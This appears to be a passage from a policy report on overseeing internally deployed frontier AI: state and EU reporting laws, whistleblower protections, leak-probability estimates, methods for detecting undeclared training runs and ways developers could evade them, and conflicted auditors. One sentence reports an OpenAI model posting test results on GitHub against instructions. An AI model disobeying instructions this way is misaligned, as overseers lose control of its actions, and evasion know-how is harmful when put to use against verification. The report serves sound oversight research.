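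| Law or code | Date of effect | Who is covered | Deadline for incident reports | What officials would receive about a model that stays internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, plus critical safety incidents |
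| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Confidential quarterly summaries of internal risk, plus safety incidents |
| European Union, Code of Practice | AI Act duties from August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Signatories with high-risk general-purpose models, a category presumed to start above 10^25 operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Possibly nothing, if the model never reaches the EU market |

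Illinois has passed a law of the same family, SB 315.

The European position is the least certain. The AI Act's duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market. Its preamble excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that only helps researchers with early experiments seems to fit this exception, but a model that writes the training data for a product sold in Europe is harder to classify, because the product might depend on it.

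The code does require signatories to disclose some information about internal work. A signatory's report on a model must describe how the model is used, including any part it plays in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. This requirement could reveal a lot about a model sold in Europe, but it helps less if the developer never has to file a report.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the duty to report incidents is similarly uncertain because it depends on a single definition whose scope is unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, to the EU's AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach. The institute suggests that the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. It proposes reading the definition in light of the law's purpose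 and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

The United States has no federal equivalent so far. Proposals in Congress include the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the latter the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but argued that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. A federal law that overrides state laws would give developers fewer sets of rules to follow, but the public would lose the chance that one state notices what another has missed.

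### What a useful report would contain

Charnock and colleagues listed what developers should disclose about internal models, to try to fill the gap that SB 53 leaves. They sorted the information into four categories and worked out how to protect trade secrets in each.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Why a developer might object | Suggested answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and how much computing they use | Rivals could learn of a new model or research strategy | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay, or publish only relative figures |
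| Usage | What tasks the models do, and how long they work without human direction | Rivals could learn how the company trains its models | Publish a broad description and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors its models, and how it has tested that monitoring | Attackers could learn how to defeat the safeguards | Redact the public version and send the full one through secure channels |
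| Governance | Which uses are prohibited, who has access and how staff report incidents | Weak procedures could embarrass the company | Keep outside reviews confidential |

They would prioritize four disclosures. A developer would explain what dangerous behaviour it looks for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, and what safeguards it uses. It would also give the share of changes to its training system that a human expert reviews. This share shows how far the company relies on AI to build more AI, and disclosing it would not reveal to rivals which methods work.

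Companies already publish some information of this kind. Anthropic disclosed that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Having published that, it could probably tell a regulator what share of its computing goes to internal use. But trade secrecy is still a reasonable objection to publishing details, because a sudden rise in that share could alert competitors to a new research effort and make them hurry, as the race models predict.

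Charnock and colleagues propose a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The first wide use of Mythos Preview would probably have triggered one in February, before the next scheduled summary. A system card alone isn't enough, because it comes out with a product and may omit unrelated internal work.

The scheme still depends on honest answers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic, because a false report could prevent a delay costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and the maximum fine is $1 million. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a duty to disclose internal weaknesses could discourage a company from looking for them.

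Access to the models makes a report much easier to check. Charnock and colleagues mention a joint assessment of internal deployment in which METR could examine the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A regulator could compare such an assessment with the companies' own summaries.

### Who may speak up

Employees can tell officials what a company has left out of its report. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would normally include a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not an accountant who notices the bill for an undeclared training run. The definition doesn't mention contractors.

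SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information shows such a violation or danger, but doesn't need proof. The report can go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. Journalists are not on the list, so the act does not protect an employee who takes the same evidence to a newspaper.

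Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. SB 53 expressly preserves this right, so an accountant could still report a company that lied in its published documents. The protections differ most when something is dangerous but legal. A safety researcher who warns the Attorney General about it has explicit protection under SB 53, but an engineer on another team may not.

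Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, dates a major set of Assembly amendments to September 5, 2025, 24 days before Newsom signed the bill. The word "illusion" is too strong for the safety staff whom the law covers, but it is more accurate for most of the people who might see evidence of a hidden project.

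Covered employees do get substantial help if their employer retaliates. They must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A court can intervene before the case is over, and must consider whether retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. It can also order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

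Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who used it. Officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except for reports that accuse them. This should help when middle managers have hidden a problem, but less when the whole leadership wants to keep quiet, since the employee would be asking the company to investigate itself.

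OpenAI's former exit agreements show how contracts can discourage employees from speaking up. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to give up shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the promise. Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to the shares.

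That summer, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements had unlawfully discouraged staff from contacting regulators. SB 53 now bars frontier developers from making contracts that stop covered employees from using the protected channels, but it doesn't bar companies from asking those employees not to criticise them in public. A former employee could therefore be allowed to warn the Attorney General but still be afraid to talk to a reporter.

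Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or serious dangers to public safety. The bill would let employees who suffer retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not use employment contracts to remove these rights. It would most help staff outside California and those in California whom SB 53 does not cover.

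### Paying people who report

SB 53 protects employees from some losses but doesn't pay them for information. The SEC protects informants and also pays them between 10% and 30% of the money collected when a tip leads to penalties above $1 million. By September 2024 it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, and its largest single award was $279 million.

A reward has to be large to match what an employee at a frontier developer can lose. Suppose speaking up would cost someone $5 million in pay and shares. If the tip has a 25% chance of leading to a $100 million penalty, and the award is 20% of the penalty, the expected reward is also $5 million. A risk-averse employee would still prefer to say nothing, especially since an award can take years.

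The same system would achieve little with SB 53's fines, because even 30% of the maximum penalty for one violation is $300,000. If the EU adopted the SEC's percentages, its maximum fine for the imaginary developer with $65 billion in annual revenue would allow a reward of $195 million to $585 million. But large rewards could attract false accusations, or tempt an employee to delay reporting while a violation grew more serious and the expected penalty rose.

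The SEC's programme covers violations of securities law. An Anthropic employee who believed the company had misled shareholders about its safety tests could now seek a reward under it. Knowing about a dangerous internal model would not qualify someone for a reward unless the company had also deceived investors.

### How long a secret lasts

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), by the physicist David Robert Grimes, uses a simple model of how secrets leak to examine whether large alleged conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed hidden. The same calculation gives a rough idea of how long a group could keep quiet about an AI model.

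Let p be the chance that one person exposes the secret in a year. If N people know and act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

y = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treated y as a constant yearly rate, which makes the chance of exposure within t years

1 − exp(−t × y)

He estimated p from three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, an experiment in Tuskegee, Alabama, in which doctors left syphilis patients untreated, and flawed forensic work at the Federal Bureau of Investigation. He assumed that each secret had a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it came out. The surveillance programme lasted about six years, which gives a y of about 0.12. Dividing that among the agency's 30,000 staff gives a yearly p of about 4 in a million. The forensic case involved about 500 people over six years, which gives a p of about 245 in a million.

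| People who know | Exposed within 1 year, low p | Exposed within 5 years, low p | Exposed within 1 year, high p | Exposed within 5 years, high p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 2% | 20% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 18% | 60% | 99% |

The two values of p differ by a factor of 60. At the high value, a company could hardly expect 10,000 people to keep a secret for five years, but at the low value it would probably succeed. The low value is likely too low for people who really know a secret, because Grimes counted the surveillance agency's entire staff, many of whom would not have known about the programme.

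However, all three secrets eventually came out, and leaving out those that never did makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. The model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak, regardless of what their colleagues do. In a real company, an employee may speak up because a respected colleague has done so, or stay silent because the company has just dismissed a colleague.

The formula also has an error. If 10,000 people know and p is high, the chance that at least one leaks within a year is 91%, but the table gives 60%. Grimes treated a yearly probability, which cannot exceed 1, as a rate, so his result for one year can never rise above about 63%, however many people know. The error is small when the yearly probability is small, so it doesn't affect the first row much.

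Frontier AI secrets may also need to last only a few months. Kokotajlo guesses that new capabilities stay unannounced for three to nine months. With 1,000 people and the high value of p, the model gives about a 5% chance of exposure within three months and 15% within nine. On these figures, a developer could usually count on its staff to keep quiet until the next model was ready.

Recent experience suggests that information about AI companies leaks faster. The existence of Mythos Preview leaked within six weeks of its first internal use, although through a publishing mistake rather than an employee speaking up. The insiders who talked to Mills revealed that powerful unreleased models existed but gave outsiders little they could test. A regulator who needs to know what a model can do would want its test results, and far fewer people may have those than know the model exists.

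Automated research could make secrets easier to keep by reducing the number of people who know them. If a project needed 50 people instead of 1,000, the five-year chance of exposure at the high value of p would fall from 66% to 6%. The company could also afford to pay each of them more to stay. If AI systems took over the safety testing, SB 53's legal protections would cover fewer employees.

An AI worker can also expose a secret, as OpenAI found when its model posted test results on GitHub against instructions. But regulators can't rely on this, because developers are trying, for good reasons, to stop models from disobeying. Regulators could instead require companies to give a minimum number of people access to the full test results and a protected right to report them. That would preserve some human witnesses even if the company no longer needed people for the research.

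### Enforcement so far

Officials have not publicly announced a penalty under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied. The dispute depended partly on how to read ambiguous wording in the framework, which shows a weakness of letting companies write the standard that the state enforces.

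California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on older and broader laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) gives a similar account, and neither report mentions a claim under SB 53. These laws may also offer stronger remedies. Associated Press reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from conduct he considers risky. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million.

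California had to subpoena OpenAI for information about its incidents nine months after SB 53 took effect. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. OpenAI said at the time that it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In a later lawsuit, the state accuses OpenAI of leaving detailed questions unanswered. Whether or not OpenAI cooperated, the reports that SB 53 requires had evidently not given the Attorney General the information he wanted.

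Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules. Because companies know the most about their models, the law lets them design and explain their own precautions, and the government then verifies what they say. In their view, an overly detailed early law could lock in bad rules, but waiting for certainty could leave the public exposed.

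But Ziosi and colleagues also say that California needs stronger ways to evaluate models and must ensure developers report enough about serious incidents. They want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which would make internal models more important. One contributor to the report has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic. That experience may be useful, but it gives readers a reason to check how the report treats both organisations.

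*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that resemble existing industry practice had become law. The laws that passed therefore require the leading developers to do much of what they already did. But they also make false statements about safety punishable and impose the same duties on large competitors that had published less.

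The state has trouble verifying even whether a company is covered, since usually only the company knows how much computation it used. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, considering, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a model or developer is covered.

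## Detecting training runs that nobody has declared

California relies on developers to report how much computation they have used, but outsiders can sometimes estimate it. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them, and enough power and cooling to run them for months. Suppliers, utilities and neighbours can notice all of this. They are much less likely to notice an extra run in a known data centre.

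### The size of a run at the legal threshold

Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the state laws, on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. An H100 can perform about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume the run achieves 40% of that speed. In 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, one chip performs

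0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP

The run therefore needs about 32,500 chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, they would cost $975 million.

Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the 4,060 or so servers would draw about 41 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses might add 10%, bringing the total to roughly 45 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rougher figure of one kilowatt per chip, which gives about 33 megawatts.

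In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's AI business, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. The hypothetical run would use less than 5% of that power. If it used the whole site at the same efficiency, it would finish in a little over four days.

A company that builds a new 45-megawatt site for an undeclared training run needs land, a power connection, cooling equipment and a billion dollars' worth of chips, but one that already operates a much larger site can start the same run there without buying anything. Outsiders are therefore more likely to notice a new site than an extra run at an existing one. To detect the extra run, someone has to check what the chips in a declared data centre are being used for.

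### Following the chips

Very few companies can make the hardware needed to train frontier AI. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government could use these bottlenecks to build a chip registry that records each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. Seven of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such a registry.

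A registry would show who could carry out a large run, but not who had. It would also omit chips sold before it began unless their owners declared them. Public information can fill part of that gap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could carry out about 30 runs like the imaginary one at once, but they are not necessarily in one place.

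Customs records can reveal chips that cross a border. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for imports far larger than a region's declared data centres need. The US government already checks some defence exports before and after shipment, and it could check AI chips in a similar way. But these records only help if the importer describes the goods truthfully, and they don't cover chips that a company buys domestically.

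US smuggling cases show how buyers get around these records. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. They used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments from China. At $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, a sixth of what the imaginary run needs.

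Other cases were only accusations when the department announced them. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through other Asian countries. They alleged that 400 older chips had reached China and that officers had stopped two later shipments. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected to a US server maker over the diversion of servers to China. The indictment describes about $2.5 billion in sales to a company in Southeast Asia, and alleges that the defendants displayed thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors.

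If that last allegation is true, an auditor must do more than count boxes. The guilty pleas also show that investigators can reconstruct a smuggling operation from payments and paperwork, but perhaps only after many of the chips are gone. These cases do not show how many smugglers are never caught, and none involves an undeclared training run. A US developer does not need to smuggle chips that it can lawfully buy at home.

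### Cloud contracts and payments

A developer can rent chips instead of buying them. The hypothetical run would use about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A cloud provider would certainly notice an order that large. Rules on customer checks would require the provider to find out who was behind the order and to report unusually large jobs.

The United States had begun to require something similar. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes rules that required US companies to notify the government of large data centres, frontier training runs and large foreign jobs on their cloud services. Those rules depended on a presidential order that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Belfield also proposed giving auditors regular, anonymised reports on how the largest data centres were being used.

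Customer checks work best on a customer who has to rent computing power from an independent company. A developer with its own data centres has no outside provider to report it, and a customer who uses several providers may look small to each of them. Only two of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such checks.

Banks could also help detect undeclared training runs by flagging unusual purchases of AI hardware and comparing the results with customs data, as Wasil and colleagues propose. US banks already report suspicious transactions to a financial crime agency, and in the early 2010s one such report helped uncover an international bribery scheme. Flagging purchases could expose a front company that suddenly buys thousands of chips, but it would reveal little about a leading developer, for which such purchases are normal. Renting the chips for the imaginary run would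 cost about 0.02% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had committed to spend by September 2026.

### Finding a hidden building

Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. It could fit into 2,000 square metres, but it would need large cooling towers or chillers that buildings of that size rarely have. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features visible from above.

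Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts. They rely on one study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Four sites are too few to set a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

Epoch AI already combines satellite images with building permits and company documents to catalogue large sites that nobody is trying to hide. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, its catalogue covered sites holding 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had concentrated on large, visible sites, so the low share does not mean that companies were hiding the rest.

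Electricity records are another clue, because a data centre uses a lot of power day and night, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough that investigators could check them one by one. At 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, hidden among millions of ordinary businesses with similar electricity use.

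The imaginary 45-megawatt site would be easy to find if its owner made no effort to hide it. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and the imaginary run's chip count falls in that range. Hiding a site requires more builders and suppliers to keep quiet, though, which makes a leak more likely.

### Checking what a known site is doing

Electricity use can also help show what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. In large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, which uses a lot of power, and then exchange their results, which uses less. This cycle repeats about once a second and gives the site's power use a regular rhythm. Serving customers produces no such rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

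Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could pick up this rhythm. The rhythm drifts in a real run, since one slow chip can hold up all the others, so they adapted a sonar technique that follows a signal as its frequency changes. In simulated five-minute recordings, the technique detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and gave a false alarm in 1% of recordings that contained no training run. The meter has to take only two readings a second.

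They also simulated eight ways an operator might disguise training. Only making the work extremely irregular defeated the method, hiding the run in up to 73% of recordings. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Monitoring 1,000 sites at that rate would produce about one false alarm a day, which inspectors could probably manage.

In small-scale tests, disguised training needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same quality. If the same held at a larger scale, the hypothetical run would need roughly 63,000 to 119,000 chips to finish in 90 days.

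These results come from simulations, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off a false alarm. The simulated data centre devoted 90% of its AI power to one main job, and its normal background included four small training runs that together took 5%. The imaginary run would take about the same share of Colossus 2 as those four runs, so a single meter for the whole site would probably miss it. Inspectors would need meters on separate halls or racks.

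Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed keeping records on the chips themselves. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would save a copy of the model weights in its memory, along with a short code, called a hash, that makes any later change to the copy detectable. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions. An inspector would choose chips at random, check them for tampering, and ask for the transcript behind each saved copy. Tests would then show whether the training in the transcript could have produced those weights, and a developer that had hidden a run would be unable to account for the weights from it.

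The inspector only needs to find one chip with evidence. The chance that a randomly chosen chip has some is

q = share of the developer's chips used in the run × (1 − exp(−f × t))

where f is the average number of copies a chip saves each day and t is the number of days. To have a probability p of finding at least one such chip, the inspector must check about

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips. A copy saved before the run crosses the legal threshold doesn't prove a violation, so Shavit designed the scheme to catch runs of at least twice the threshold.

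Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and uses 32,500 of them for a run that reaches 2 × 10^26 FLOP after 180 days. Each chip saves a copy every ten days on average. In any month of the second half of the run, q is about 31%, and an inspector who checks seven chips has a better than 90% chance of catching the developer. If the developer owned a million chips, the inspector would have to check 74 to exceed 90%.

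Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch training runs at the scale of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021. Catching runs ten times larger would require about a tenth as many inspectors. There are now about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, so catching 10^26-FLOP runs might require fewer than 50 inspectors if the other assumptions held.

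The number of inspectors is therefore a smaller problem than the technology. Chipmakers would have to install the recording software and prevent owners from replacing it. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. The software would also have to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and Shavit had no reliable way to do this in 2023. Software for Nvidia's gaming chips is a limited precedent, since it could recognise one type of cryptocurrency mining and slow it down.

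Random checks also require a complete list of chips. If the developer keeps 32,500 chips off the list, an inspector can examine every listed chip without finding the undeclared training run.

Physical inspections have a longer history in other fields. The New START nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice when one country suspects another. In a data centre, inspectors could compare serial numbers with the registry and check that the chips work, which would expose dummy servers. They would still need activity records to know what the chips had done before the visit. A developer could also undermine the inspection by bribing the inspector, even if the records were good.

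### Combining the methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks on compliance with rules for large-scale AI, meant to overlap enough that one layer can catch what another misses.

| Layer | What it would reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What work each chip has done | The chips may come from suppliers that the inspectors do not trust |
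| Taps on the network | Whether data passing between chips matches the declared work | The best versions require new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Whether power use and other measurements fit the declared work | Small violations can disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
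| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the developer's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think that governments could start using the last three fairly quickly. The technical layers need more research, and a determined cheater could probably defeat the present versions. Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme, because an operator can hide a building from satellites.

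The chances of evading each of the six layers can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. If three independent checks each catch half of all violations, a violator escapes all three only 12.5% of the time. But chip records, network taps and sensors all work only if inspectors know where the chips are. A hidden data centre can therefore defeat all three at once, and inspectors would then have to rely on information from people and intelligence agencies.

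A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China check compliance through their own intelligence gathering, alongside an international body that shares everything it learns with them. It includes a promise, taken from a Cold War missile treaty, not to interfere with the other side's satellites. That could help inspectors find large sites, but the treaty would also ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and a site built for a run that small would be much harder to see.

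### Where compute thresholds stop working

The table applies the assumptions of the worked example to four proposed or existing thresholds.

| Training computation | Where the threshold appears | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban in the proposed treaty | 325 | 0.45 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU rules, as the level at which regulators presume high risk | 3,250 | 4.5 megawatts |
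| 10^26 FLOP | US state laws | 32,500 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | Bans in two other international proposals | 325,000 | 450 megawatts |

Satellites would probably miss a site built for either of the two smaller runs. A regulator can lower the threshold to cover more models, but it would then rely more on registries and inspections.

Better algorithms have a similar effect, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the computation language models need for a given level of performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. At the 8.4-month rate, a developer could reproduce the results of the imaginary run on a 10-megawatt site after about a year and a half. The most capable models may still need enormous sites, because their developers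 use better algorithms too, but a model that was at the frontier two years ago can still be dangerous.

Developers can also spread training across several sites. This used to be inefficient because the chips have to exchange a lot of data, but methods that need less communication are improving. Each site might then be too small to attract attention. Chip registries would still help, because the developer would need a similar number of chips in total. They would help much less if training could run efficiently on ordinary consumer hardware, which no registry is likely to cover.

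A model can also become more capable after its original training. A developer can often get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each question, and California's threshold doesn't count that computation. A model below the threshold could therefore be as useful inside the company as one above it. Some later training consists largely of the model attempting tasks, and the power use of this training may look more like that of a model serving customers.

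None of the hardware methods can find a copied model. Shavit points out that once a developer has trained a model in violation of the rules, anyone who has the weights can copy them without leaving a trace. Inspectors therefore have to find the run while it is under way or soon afterwards.

### Other ways to decide who needs oversight

Testing what a model can do would measure its danger more directly than counting the operations used to train it. But a test requires access to the model, which regulators can't get if they don't know it exists. A compute threshold can apply before there is a model to test.

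*Certified Safe* (2024) therefore combines the two. A developer planning a run above a high threshold would need permission before training, and would have to estimate how the model's capabilities would develop. The regulator would approve the model's release only after experiments showed that it met agreed safety requirements. The paper acknowledges that computation may be a poor way to tell dangerous models from safe ones, and that developers might use models internally without permission. It recommends more research on tracking computation, because an approval system can't control a run that nobody has declared.

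Shavit describes more specific rules. For example, a developer might have to stop training a coding model once the training had used more than a certain amount of computation and the model had reached a certain score on a test. Such a rule would target dangerous skills better than a single threshold, but inspectors would need to know much more about the training.

A regulator could also apply its rules to companies instead of models, as California partly does with its revenue test. If it covered every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI development, it would not have to prove that a particular training run had crossed the threshold. Such a rule could include Safe Superintelligence, which California's revenue test largely exempts. It would miss a small group that trained a dangerous model cheaply, and companies might disagree with the regulator about which spending counts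 as AI development.

Kembery would pay more attention to access to algorithms, the security of sensitive research, and computing spread across many sites. This might help when dangerous models no longer need large data centres. But ideas are harder to track than chips, and restricting their publication could obstruct useful research.

### Cost, privacy and surveillance

Monitoring with a few power meters and several dozen inspectors would cost little compared with a data centre. But Baker and colleagues estimate that the more precise methods could need a sensor or network tap for nearly every AI chip, which means making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. A government should decide how small a violation it needs to detect before paying for the more precise methods.

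Training transcripts would contain trade secrets, and spies could use a device that reads traffic between chips. Hashes help because an inspector can confirm that a record is genuine without first reading it. But someone eventually has to check the training itself. Shavit wanted to do this without showing the inspector the data or weights, but the method still had unsolved problems.

A government could also use the system to control people who pose no danger. A chip registry would tell the government who owns powerful computers, and a remote switch would let it disable a political opponent's machines as easily as a reckless company's. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting monitoring to operations with thousands of high-end chips and requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses an enforcement tool. These safeguards are most convincing while dangerous training needs very large amounts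 of hardware. Shavit rejects the monitoring of personal computers as unethical, so if dangerous training becomes possible on them, this kind of oversight will not detect it.

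## Auditors and evaluators paid by the developers they check

Power meters and chip records help only if the people who read them report honestly. Most current proposals would give much of the checking to private auditors whom the developer chooses and pays. An experiment with factories in India showed that auditors hired this way can be unreliable, and that they behave much better when somebody else hires them.

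### How the conflict of interest works

Suppose a developer needs an outside report on whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and its own safety rules allow a success rate of up to 3% on a set of test attacks. Three honest auditors would test the model in different ways and find success rates of 2%, 4% and 6%. If the developer knows roughly how strict each auditor is, it can hire the first and publish a report that the model is within the limit. The public then sees only the mildest result, even though nobody has lied.

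The fee gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Suppose it earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes for four more years of work. If an unfavourable report would cut its chance of keeping the client from 90% to 40%, the report would cost it an average of $2 million in lost fees. The auditor can also save money by testing less, since a developer that wants a clean report has little reason to complain. Neither incentive requires a bribe or a secret deal.

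The developer also controls what the auditor sees, as OpenAI does with Apollo Research. An auditor who keeps asking to see more may not get another contract.

Reputation also gives auditors a reason to be strict, because a clean report from a notoriously lenient auditor reassures nobody. But many organisations that assess AI are small, which makes them vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. Donations can reduce that dependence. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards two years of work by 14 staff. But donors can also have a stake in how auditing develops. AVERI's donors include Fathom, a group that promotes licensed private auditors, and the AI Underwriting Company, an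 insurer.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat, a state in western India, have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney smoke, and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

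Nobody involved trusted the reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors offered reports for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At those prices, they can't have taken all the required measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied all 473 plants subject to these private audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the existing ones.

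| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a price it negotiates | A central fund pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that affect the auditor | Engineers from independent colleges repeat 20% of the readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 52,500 for the most accurate half |

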